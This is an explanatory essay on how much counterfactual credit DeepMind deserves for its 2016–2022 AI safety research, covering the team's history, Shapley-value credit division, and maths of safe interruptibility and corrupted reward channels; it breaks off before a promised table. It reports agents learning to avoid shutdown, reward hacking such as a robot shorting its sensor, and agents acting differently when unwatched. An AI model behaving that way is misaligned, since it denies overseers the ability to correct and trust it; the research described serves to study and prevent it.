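# Counterfactual credit for DeepMind's technical safety research, 2016–2022

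## DeepMind's safety team and the field it joined in 2016

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London that was founded in 2010 and bought by Google in 2014. In March 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Around the same time, a small group inside the company began to publish on AI safety, the technical problem of building AI systems that do what their designers intend without causing damage. By 2022 the group and its collaborators had studied agents that people can interrupt, ways to learn a goal from human judgements, and penalties for side effects. They had also built test environments for unsafe behaviour, collected examples of systems gaming their objectives, and studied systems that learn the wrong goal from a correct reward.

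DeepMind's counterfactual credit for that work is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if Google had never had DeepMind. Even if the work was good, the credit could be small, because a university, a nonprofit, OpenAI or Google Brain (Google's other AI laboratory, in California) might have produced the same results, perhaps later. Estimating the credit therefore depends on who else was active in 2016 and what they had already written.

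### Reinforcement learning in one example

Most of the work concerns reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a reward. A reward function, which a person usually writes, determines the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

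A designer might train a robot to carry a box across a room by giving it 1 point for delivering the box and subtracting 0.1 for every step, to discourage delay. The straight route takes three steps but goes through a vase, while the route around the vase takes five. Going straight earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and going around earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so a robot that tries both often enough will settle on the straight route and break the vase every time. The learning algorithm has worked correctly, because this is the best policy for a reward function that has no term for vases.

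A penalty of more than 0.2 for breaking the vase would solve the problem in this room, but other rooms contain other hazards, such as an electrical socket or freshly painted walls, and each would need its own penalty. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses the box and the vase, without the numbers, to make the general point that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to everything else in it.

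### How the team formed

Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief scientist of DeepMind, led its safety work, according to NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, a digest of a January 2017 interview. The company then had about 400 employees. In a 2011 interview with the website LessWrong, Legg had said that human extinction would probably happen eventually and that technology would likely play a part, though he saw a big difference between extinction within a year of human-level AI and extinction within a million years.

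DeepMind's first well-known safety paper came before its best-known safety hires. By June 2016, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had written *Safely Interruptible Agents*, on how to interrupt an RL agent repeatedly without it learning from the interruptions. Over a hundred media articles mentioned the paper, according to the institute's *Annual Review 2016*, and the idea became known as the "big red button".

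Later that year Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega joined DeepMind's safety group as research scientists. Business Insider, which reported the hires, said it was unclear when the group had formed. Ortega had a doctorate in machine learning from Cambridge and applied ideas from information theory and statistical mechanics to decision-making. Krakovna had a doctorate in statistics from Harvard and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks to humanity's survival. By her own account in the institute's *Victoria Krakovna*, she became convinced of the importance of AI safety as a graduate student, and researchers she met at the institute's events helped move her thesis towards machine learning.

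Leike's background was in theory. He did his doctorate under Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University and then, according to 80,000 Hours, a brief postdoc at the Future of Humanity Institute before joining DeepMind and, later, OpenAI. His thesis was about AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. AIXI takes a weighted average of the predictions of every computer program that could be generating its observations, then searches all possible sequences of actions for the one with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI because it would have to run infinitely many programs, but researchers can prove theorems about it.

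In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike explains why he left that approach. Deep reinforcement learning, which combines RL with large neural networks, had started to work, first on Atari games and then on Go, but it had very little theory behind it. Proving things about such systems looked very hard, while experiments looked more feasible because the agents already existed. Much of what the team published from 2017 on is experimental, though some theoretical work continued.

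What did the team think it was working on? Leike gave the short version in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*: give a powerful system an objective that is easy to write down, and "you get what you specified but not what you wanted". In 2018 the team set out a fuller plan, with three headings that also appear in DeepMind's *Safety and Ethics*:

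- Specification is the problem of giving a system an objective that matches what its designers want.
- Robustness is the problem of keeping it within safe limits when conditions change or somebody attacks it.
- Assurance covers the means of watching and controlling a system once it is running, such as tools for reading its decisions and a way to interrupt it.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) draws an exact line between specification and robustness problems. It scores each agent with a performance function that the agent never sees. An environment poses a specification problem if this function differs from the reward function, and a robustness problem if the two are the same but the agent may still fail. The vase is a specification problem, while a robot that loses points for falling, learns to walk on carpet and then falls on ice has a robustness problem.

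By 2019, according to Leike, DeepMind's safety team had three subteams. One studied what incentives agents have in different situations, another examined trained agents to find out how they make decisions, and his own worked on learning reward functions from people. He called DeepMind's overall approach a portfolio because nobody knew which line of work would succeed.

### Who else was working on safety

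In May and June 2016 the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute held a 22-day colloquium on safe AI in Berkeley. Attendance gives some idea of the field's size. Over fifty people from 25 institutions came at some point, and about fifteen were there on an average day.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research centre at Oxford led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, with about 24 people, including associates and support staff. Only some of them worked on technical safety, and those who did had close ties to DeepMind. The two groups met weekly and held a monthly seminar that alternated between Oxford and London. FHI's Owain Evans worked with Leike and others on RL agents that are penalized for observing their reward, a theoretical problem related to scarce human feedback.

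The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, did mathematical research. Its research team doubled from three people to six in 2015, according to MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017). Its main result of 2016 was a theory of logical induction, which describes how a reasoner can hold sensible degrees of belief about mathematical statements it has not yet worked out, such as a claim about the fiftieth digit of π. This work had little to do with training neural networks, but MIRI also published a second research agenda in 2016 that was aimed at machine learning and included impact measures.

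The computer scientist Stuart Russell was setting up the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. The centre began with a five-year grant of $5,555,550 from the funder Open Philanthropy. The centre's *UC Berkeley* (2016) dates the grant to 29 August. Open Philanthropy listed inverse reinforcement learning among the centre's likely topics. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent watches behaviour and tries to work out the reward function behind it, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well. Russell's group had already published *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which a human and an agent work together towards the human's goals, and Evans led a discussion of that paper at one of the FHI–DeepMind seminars.

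Hutter's group at the Australian National University (ANU) studied whether idealised agents would tamper with their own reward, rewrite themselves, or let people correct them. The group mattered to DeepMind more than its size would suggest. Legg and Leike had both been Hutter's doctoral students (Legg in Switzerland, before Hutter moved to Australia), and the gridworlds paper lists Tom Everitt, another Hutter student, as affiliated with both DeepMind and ANU.

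OpenAI, in San Francisco, was a few months old. John Schulman, a reinforcement learning researcher there, co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote the paper, were working at OpenAI by 2017, when it began to collaborate with DeepMind on safety.

It is hard to say exactly who else was working on technical safety, because people moved between research groups, wrote papers across them and attended the same seminars. Several of DeepMind's safety researchers had been doing safety research elsewhere a few months earlier.

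### What "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had already listed

*Concrete Problems* had six authors, none of them at DeepMind. Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané were at Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford, Christiano at Berkeley and Schulman at OpenAI. Olah (2016) announced the paper for Google on 22 June 2016 in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. He complained that most earlier discussion of AI risk had been hypothetical and speculative, and argued for grounding it in real machine learning research. *Concrete Problems* sorts the ways a well-meant system can cause an accident into five problems, and illustrates each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

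| Problem | What goes wrong | The cleaning robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative side effects | The objective leaves out things that matter | Knocks over a vase because that is faster |
| Reward hacking | The objective has a loophole | Disables its vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | The true objective is too expensive to check often | Must treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper, with few chances to ask |
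| Safe exploration | Trial and error includes disastrous trials | Puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | The new setting differs from the training setting | Uses office habits on a factory floor |

Amodei and colleagues found a sizeable earlier literature on safe exploration and distributional shift, but much less on side effects and reward hacking. They sketched quite specific approaches to the latter two.

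An obvious way to limit side effects is to penalise the agent for changing its environment. The crudest penalty is $d(s_i, s_0)$, the distance between the present state $s_i$ and the starting state $s_0$, but this gives the agent a reason to stop anything from changing, including natural processes and other people's actions. A better version compares the future under the agent's policy with the future under a passive policy $\pi_{null}$, in which the robot stands still, so that the agent is penalised only for what it changed itself. That needs a sensible definition of "passive", because a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box is not passive. It also needs a distance measure that settles whether a spinning fan counts as a constant environment or a constantly changing one.

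Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising an agent's *potential* to affect its environment, measured by empowerment, which is roughly how many bits of information the agent's possible actions could transmit to its future state. They noted that this measure can miss large effects, since a button that cuts the power to a million homes gives only one bit of control (press it or don't). They also noted that the penalty could lead an agent to smash a vase now to reduce its control over the vase later. As a first experiment, they proposed a toy world in which an agent moves a block among vases it hasn't been told to avoid.

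The paper argues that cases of reward hacking share causes and are not just careless mistakes by individual designers. One cause is that the agent sees the world only through imperfect sensors, so a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. Another is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, if an office gets cleaner as the robot uses more bleach, and the designer rewards bleach use, the robot can pour bleach down the drain. An agent can exploit a learned reward function in the same way wherever the function gives mistakenly high scores.

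For scalable oversight, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested training a model to predict the reward from a small number of real evaluations and using its predictions the rest of the time. It cited earlier work that had done a version of this with direct human feedback, and called the approach "eminently feasible". Its toy example was an agent that learns Atari games from a handful of reward signals. Christiano and Amodei later co-wrote a 2017 paper with DeepMind researchers in which agents learned to play Atari games from human choices between short video clips.

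The list in *Concrete Problems* previews only part of DeepMind's programme. It mentions the shutdown of an agent only in passing, as an interesting problem in its own right. It has no close match for goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. The nearest entry, on distributional shift, is mostly about silent and unpredictable bad decisions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) allows a rough comparison through a chart of several groups' safety agendas, with those of FHI, ANU and Russell's centre inferred from recent papers. DeepMind's entry has eight problems, taken from the gridworlds paper. Four of them (side effects, reward gaming, safe exploration and distributional shift) have direct counterparts in *Concrete Problems*. Three others appear under other agendas in the chart: interruptibility under FHI,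 self-modification under ANU, and defence against adversaries under a separate Berkeley agenda. Only the absent supervisor, the problem of an agent that behaves differently when nobody is watching, appears in neither *Concrete Problems* nor another group's agenda.

People noticed *Concrete Problems* at once, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), a critique, still describes it as a commonly cited taxonomy. Krakovna, then still writing for the Future of Life Institute, called the paper a milestone in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain* (2016), published on the day of Google's announcement. She listed defining what it means for an agent to have a low impact on its environment as one of the key challenges. Within two years she was publishing on that question at DeepMind.

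### The work in order of date

- 2016 onwards: mathematical work on agents' incentives, beginning with *Safely Interruptible Agents* and continuing with corrupted rewards and causal diagrams.
- 2017–2018: *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, with OpenAI, followed by DeepMind's research agenda on reward modelling.
- November 2017: *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments.
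- 2018–2020: Krakovna's public list of specification gaming examples, and a DeepMind article that explained the pattern to a wider audience.
- 2018–2020: impact measures, which penalise an agent for unnecessary changes to its surroundings.
- 2021–2022: goal misgeneralisation, and automated red teaming, in which one language model searches for inputs that make another misbehave.

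## How to judge what would have happened anyway

If a university group would have published the same result two years after DeepMind did, then DeepMind's contribution was to make the result available two years early. The university group is the substitute, meaning the person or group most likely to have produced the result in the baseline world, where Google never had DeepMind. For a single piece of work, the counterfactual credit is

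$$C = v \times D + L$$

Here $v$ is the value of having the result for a year, $D$ is the expected delay in years before the substitute's version appears, and $L$ is any difference that lasts after that, in both the quality of the work and the direction of the field. $L$ can be negative, for example if a popular test draws researchers towards the wrong problem.

Suppose a laboratory publishes a test for unsafe behaviour that is worth 4 units a year and stays useful for ten years, so that its total value is 40. Without the laboratory, there is a 60% chance that a university publishes a similar test one year later, a 30% chance that it takes three years, and a 10% chance that nobody publishes one within the ten years. The expected delay is

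$$D = 0.6 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 10 = 2.5 \text{ years}$$

which is worth 4 × 2.5 = 10 units. If the university's version would also have been clumsier, at an expected cost of 2 units over the remaining years, the laboratory's credit is 12, or 30% of what its test is worth.

The 10% chance that nobody steps in adds a full year to the expected delay, more than the 60% chance of a quick substitute does. This is a problem because there is usually the least evidence about the unlikely case. Treating $v$ as constant is also a simplification, since a one-year delay may lose no value if nobody uses the test for its first three years.

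Researchers sometimes estimate their own effect in time. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system against a model of human judgements. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* he makes what he calls a wild guess that his work there from 2017 to 2020, including early language model training, brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He also thinks that somebody was bound to develop RLHF eventually, which a critic disputes in the comments. Even if Christiano is right, the credit for RLHF depends on how soon someone else would have developed it.

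### How often somebody else makes the same discovery

Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office, as Brian Potter recounts, quoted in (Roughly) Daily (2025). If such cases are typical, someone else would have made most discoveries soon afterwards, and most discoverers deserve little counterfactual credit.

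*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 inventions that more than one person made at about the same time. It concludes that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and doesn't depend on any single inventor. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further, proposing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that only one person seems to have made, according to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on his work. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries stayed unknown after his death until other people made them again.

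According to Brooke, Merton thought that when a discovery has only one known discoverer, others would have made it too if they hadn't been forestalled. Scientists worry about priority because they expect rivals, and rivals have little reason to continue once a result is public. The lack of a competing paper is therefore weak evidence that nobody else would have written one.

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators are paying attention to the problem. He also thought that one scientific genius did the work of a considerable number of less talented scientists. So on his view, removing an exceptional group could delay even an inevitable discovery for a long time.

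Ogburn and Thomas's list of inventions with several independent inventors can't show how common such inventions are, because it leaves out those with only one inventor. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that estimate the proportion. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, but only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. Assuming that those projects were on average half finished, Clancy puts the risk at about 2.5% per project. Structural biology has unusually complete records, because researchers deposit their protein models in a shared database before publication. In that field, 2.9% of proteins had independent discoverers.

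Clancy uses these figures to roughly estimate what happens when a researcher gives up on an idea. If somebody else has probability $p$ of publishing it each year, the probability that nobody does within 20 years is $(1-p)^{20}$. For $p$ between 2% and 3%, that is between 67% and 54%, so nobody else would probably publish a typical paper's idea for two decades. At 10% a year, the probability falls to 12%, and the average wait is $1/p$, or ten years.

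These calculations assume that $p$ stays constant, but it might rise as people fill in the surrounding knowledge, or fall as the field moves on. It also varies a great deal between ideas. For example, the proteins that looked most likely to attract citations also attracted far more research groups. This variation helps to reconcile the low rates in Clancy's studies (2–3% for an ordinary paper) with Lemley's report in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that almost all significant new technologies were invented at nearly the same time by two or more independent teams.

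Newer evidence supports the same conclusion, but with a looser definition of "the same discovery". *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) examines 12,564 influential papers that displaced earlier work, meaning that later authors tended to cite the new paper without its references. It treats papers that displaced the same predecessor as versions of one breakthrough, such as Alan Turing's and Alonzo Church's separate reformulations of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Some predecessors were displaced by many more papers than chance would predict. However, two papers can displace the same predecessor without containing the same result, so this is better evidence that somebody would have moved a field forward than that they would have moved it in the same way. Li and colleagues also conclude that funding and collaboration still affect how and when breakthroughs happen.

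The Cold War came closer to an experiment without one group of researchers. Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation for decades, and Andrei Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow whose subfields received much less attention in the United States. When contact resumed, a Soviet colleague helped the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. But Clancy notes that it is far from clear that the new contact transformed the quality of mathematics, perhaps because both sides had already found the most important ideas.

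For DeepMind's research, a substitute is more likely where people already thought the problem important than where its importance became clear later. *Concrete Problems* had already listed side effects and reward hacking, but not goal misgeneralisation, so a substitute is more likely for work on the first two. However, $p$ also depends on how many people were able and willing to work on a problem, and in 2016 few were, even for the listed problems.

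### Dividing the credit for joint work

The formula compares the world with and without one producer. The result is harder to interpret when two groups produce something together, as OpenAI and DeepMind did with the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. Suppose OpenAI alone would have achieved 80 units, DeepMind alone 30, and the two together 100.

DeepMind's marginal contribution is the progress that would not have happened without it. If total progress is 100 units and would have been 80 without DeepMind, that contribution is 20. If total progress would have been 30 without OpenAI, OpenAI's marginal contribution is 70. The two contributions add up to only 90 because they leave out the 10 units that either group would have achieved without the other.

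The Shapley value divides all 100 units among the participants. Each participant's share is the amount they add when they join, averaged over every order in which the participants could join one at a time. With two participants, there are only two orders.

| Order of joining | DeepMind adds | OpenAI adds | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind, then OpenAI | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| OpenAI, then DeepMind | 20 | 80 | 100 |
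| Average (Shapley value) | 25 | 75 | 100 |

A shortcut for two parties is to give each what it could achieve alone plus half of the gain from working together. Here the gain is 100 − 80 − 30 = −10 because the groups overlap, so each receives 5 less than it could achieve alone.

The two rules give similar results in this example, but they can differ widely. If each group could have achieved all 100 alone, both marginal contributions are zero. If neither could have achieved anything alone, both are 100, which adds up to 200 units of credit for 100 units of work. Each group's Shapley value is 50 in both cases.

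Nuño Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, sees such results as a reason to abandon marginal credit. Under the marginal rule, Newton and Leibniz each get no credit for calculus, because the other would have invented it anyway. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. It is also the only rule that meets four conditions: the credits sum to the total, equal contributors get equal credit, credits from separate projects add up, and someone who never makes a difference gets nothing.

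Sempere also argues that marginal credit leads people to choose badly. Alice and Bob each have $1,000. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units, or separately fund two $1,000 projects worth 10 units each. If they fund the joint project, each can claim a marginal contribution of 15, because the project would fail if either withdrew. That is more than the 10 each could claim for a separate project, but the total is 15 units instead of 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so choosing by Shapley value leads to the better outcome.

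Defenders of marginal credit reply that a total above 100% is not a problem. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a debate with three judges, two of whom vote for the winner. The victory needed the winner and both of those judges, so each of the three is responsible for it. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, rejected the idea that each participant in a joint effort produces a fixed share of the benefit. He held that people should look at the difference an act makes compared with the alternatives.

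In one of Parfit's cases, four people standing on a platform can save a hundred trapped miners. One of them could instead leave and save ten other people single-handedly, and a fifth person would then take the empty place. An equal share of the miners is 25 lives, which seems to favour staying, but leaving saves 110 people instead of 100. *Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020) answers that Shapley values favour leaving. With its inputs, the Shapley value for that person is 28 for leaving and 26 for staying. This ranking is correct, but 28 is a poor measure of what the person changed by leaving, which was ten lives.

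Sempere quotes another objection, from the philosopher Toby Ord. If Bob has already paid his $1,000 towards the joint project, Alice can add 15 units by completing it or 10 by funding something else. A simple use of Shapley values would credit her with only 7.5 for completing it, so she would choose the worse option if she followed them. Ord suggested applying Shapley values only to decisions that are still open, and treating settled ones as part of the background. Sempere responded that people who treat commitments as fixed invite others to manipulate them by committing first. But he had become somewhat less enthusiastic about Shapley values by then, after commenters warned against treating them as a complete answer. In his later essay, he also points out that the result depends on how one counts the participants. If two organisations are both necessary to save 30 puppies, each gets credit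 for 15. If one of them splits into two necessary parts, each of the three participants gets 10, so the organisation that split gets 20 in total.

The disagreement matters less for past work, since nobody is still deciding whether to do it. In the invented example, the world would have 80 units without DeepMind instead of 100, so DeepMind's counterfactual credit is 20. The Shapley figure of 25 is a reasonable way to divide praise for the joint result, but it does not measure what the world would have lost without DeepMind.

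### Two difficulties with the baseline world

If DeepMind had not existed, its researchers would have worked elsewhere, and several of them had been doing safety research before they joined. The closest substitute for a DeepMind paper may therefore be the work the same researchers would have done at another institution.

DeepMind's credit as an employer depends on what its researchers could do there that they couldn't have done elsewhere. In an example from Sempere's 2019 essay, an organisation has one post, worth 100 units, and three equally good applicants who would otherwise be idle. Removing one applicant changes nothing, while removing the organisation loses all 100 units. But DeepMind's researchers would not have been idle. If the person hired would have produced 60 units at a university, the organisation's marginal credit drops to 40. The credit is higher if the university fills the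 vacancy with somebody good, because less university work is lost.

The laboratories also recruited from the same small pool. OpenAI's co-founder Sam Altman wrote that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Without DeepMind, OpenAI might have hired some of DeepMind's staff and become a stronger substitute than it was.

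The other difficulty is that OpenAI might not have existed without DeepMind. On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Elon Musk to propose a "Manhattan Project for AI", writing that if somebody was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first" (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). They founded OpenAI at the end of that year. In February 2016 Musk told another co-founder, Greg Brockman, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" (The Decoder).

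Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* concludes that DeepMind's success was probably a major reason for OpenAI's founding. That seems plausible, but the emails don't prove it. Altman's proposal names Google, which also had Google Brain, and Musk's remark about stress came after OpenAI had started. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* thinks OpenAI needed Musk's support and that he gave it because he feared Google's co-founder Larry Page would control a successful project. Musk could have feared that without DeepMind, though perhaps less strongly.

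The effect on the credit can be large. In the example where OpenAI alone achieves 80, suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody founds OpenAI in the baseline world, and that its researchers would then have achieved, say, 40 elsewhere. The expected value of the baseline world is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60, and DeepMind's marginal credit rises from 20 to 40. But the extra 20 units come from provoking a competitor, which has little to do with the quality of DeepMind's safety research. The competition may also have done harm by speeding up the race to build powerful AI, so it makes sense to keep this effect separate from the credit for particular papers.

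### Four questions for each piece of work

Nobody can measure $v$, $D$ and $L$ directly for an AI safety paper, but the answers to four easier questions give a rough idea of their size.

1. What existed before? If an earlier paper had already defined the problem or sketched the method, DeepMind can earn credit only for what it added.
2. Who was the nearest substitute, and how far behind were they? Similar papers from about the same time suggest a short delay, as long as their authors did not get the idea from DeepMind. If there were none, the delay may have been long, or potential rivals may have dropped the problem once DeepMind published.
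3. What uptake followed? Uptake means that later researchers used the result, for instance by running the test or building on the method. A citation in a list of related work is much weaker evidence of value.
4. Did the work need DeepMind's resources? A theorem needs little equipment, and its author could probably have proved it at a university. Work that needed a great deal of computing power, or engineers whom few other institutions employed, had fewer possible substitutes.

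## Mathematical work on agents' incentives: interruption, corrupted rewards and causal diagrams

A reinforcement learning agent may have incentives to act in ways its designer did not want, such as avoiding its off switch, staying near a faulty sensor that reports high rewards, or rewriting its own reward function. DeepMind's earliest safety papers analyzed these incentives mathematically. Researchers at Oxford and the Australian National University co-wrote much of this work, so it is a good place to start looking for people who might have done the same research without DeepMind.

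### Interrupting an agent without teaching it to avoid interruption

A warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. The outdoor reward is higher, so the robot should learn to go out. But it rains half the time, and when it rains a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, which gives no reward. The average reward for going outside is therefore 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The reward function was correct, but the person's interventions changed what the robot learned from it.

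Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, use this example to introduce their problem. Their solution begins by treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of an event in its environment. When an operator presses the button, the agent stops following its own policy $\pi$ and follows an interruption policy $\pi^{INT}$, such as "stand still". The policy it actually follows is

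$$\text{INT}^{\theta}(\pi) = \theta_t I\,\pi^{INT} + (1 - \theta_t I)\,\pi$$

Here $I$ is 1 if the situation calls for an interruption and 0 if it doesn't (values in between are also possible), and $\theta_t$ is the probability that the agent obeys at time $t$. This probability has to start below 1 and then rise towards 1, because an agent that always stops at the same place may never find out what lies beyond it. Under one schedule that works, the agent ignores an interruption with probability $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ visits to a state, which is 10% after 100 visits and 1% after 10,000.

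An agent is safely interruptible if, for any interruption rule and any interruption policy, some schedule of this kind still allows the agent's own policy to become optimal in the long run. "Optimal" here means that the policy would earn as much reward as possible if the agent were never interrupted again.

Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of values $Q(s,a)$, each estimating the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose the agent takes action $a$, earns $r$ and arrives in state $s'$. Both algorithms then move $Q(s,a)$ a little way towards a target:

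- Q-learning's target is $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, which uses the best action available in $s'$.
- Sarsa's target is $r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{next})$, which uses the action the agent actually takes in $s'$.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't, and a small example from their proof shows why. It has two states and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.5$, which makes later rewards count for less. In state 1, action $a$ earns 1 and leads to state 2, while action $b$ earns 0.9 and keeps the agent in state 1. In state 2, $a$ earns 1 and $b$ earns nothing. Interruptions happen only in state 2, where they force the agent to take $b$.

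1. Without interruptions, always choosing $a$ is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and always choosing $b$ in state 1 is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The agent should choose $a$.
2. If the agent obeys at least half of the interruptions, always choosing $a$ is worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.75. An agent that counts interruptions as part of its task will therefore choose $b$ and never enter state 2.
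3. When an interruption forces $b$ in state 2, Q-learning still uses the value of $a$ there, because its target takes the maximum. Its estimates for state 1 approach 2 for $a$ and 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 for $b$, so it continues to choose $a$.
4. Sarsa uses the value of the forced action $b$, so each interruption lowers its estimate for entering state 2. It eventually settles in state 1, where nobody interrupts it.

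A simple change repairs Sarsa. After an interruption, the modified algorithm computes its target with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced action, so its estimates approach the same values as they would without interruptions.

Policy-gradient methods are harder to make safe because they have no table of this kind to correct. They directly raise the probability of actions that were followed by high reward, so an interruption that reduces reward makes the actions leading up to it less likely. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which includes a small test environment for this problem, groups them with Sarsa as unsafe but sometimes fixable. Orseau and Armstrong were more cautious, calling it unclear whether such methods could easily be made safe. This gap matters more now than in 2016 because developers commonly use policy-gradient methods to train language models.

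Orseau and Armstrong also responded to the worry, raised by Nick Bostrom and others, that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown reduces its expected reward. They described an ideal agent, which no real computer could run, that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. With small changes to how it explores, this agent is safely interruptible too, at least on average over time.

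This result is a counterexample to the claim that every very capable agent must resist interruption, but it is far from a guarantee for real systems. *The Veto Variable* (2026) calls it "algorithm-specific and asymptotic", meaning that it holds for particular learning methods and only in the limit of endless learning. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, says it also requires a model of the world that leaves out the agent itself and the shutdown signals. Orseau and Armstrong left for later work the case of scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every night, which the agent should prepare for.

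### When the reward signal is wrong

The warehouse robot had a correct reward function. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied agents whose observed reward may be wrong. In their model each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot{R}(s)$, which reflects what the designer wants, and the agent observes

$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$$

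where $C_s$ is a corruption function that may differ from state to state. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum observed reward. The same model covers software bugs, deceived supervisors and wireheading, in which an agent takes over its own reward channel. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the environment from the start.

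Their impossibility result is that if any corruption function is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each possible world with an opposite one. Suppose the sensor reports 1 in the shower and 0.3 in the kitchen. In one world these readings are accurate. In the opposite world the true rewards are 0 and 0.7, and the sensor turns every reward $r$ into $1 - r$. The robot sees the same readings in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so any behavior that raises its reward in one world lowers it by the same amount in the other.

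As Everitt and colleagues say, this isn't very surprising, because a sensor that can be wrong in any way at all carries no information. A more worrying result concerns an agent that treats the observed reward purely as evidence about the true reward. In some cases this agent does almost as badly as possible, even if only a few states are corrupt and most others offer decent rewards. With 100 states that might be corrupt, its regret can be 0.99 per step out of a maximum of 1. The agent settles in the state that looks best, and if that state is corrupt, it has no other data to reveal the mistake.

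Everitt and colleagues offer two ways around the problem, one of which is to give the agent richer data. An ordinary RL agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it can't check the shower's reading against anything. If it can also ask somebody in the kitchen about the shower, it can compare the answers. If at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward of every state as long as it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states. With $q = 2$, five viewpoints are enough, because at most two are wrong and the other three form a majority.

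Stories about how people behave and occasional careful evaluations by a human supervisor could both meet this condition. Berkeley's cooperative inverse reinforcement learning may fail it, because the agent sees only what the person does in the current state.

The other remedy is to stop the agent from optimising so hard. In quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed in 2016, the agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least some threshold $\delta$, picks one at random and stays there. A high threshold promises more reward but leaves fewer states on the list, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is greater. If good states are plentiful and the agent can stay in any state it likes, the best threshold guarantees an average regret of at most

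$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states. If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, this is about 0.06. Randomness would be no help if corrupt states were scattered at random, but an agent that maximises observed reward heads straight for them.

Everitt and colleagues tested this on a small grid. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and up to four good tiles had a true reward of 0.9. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each.

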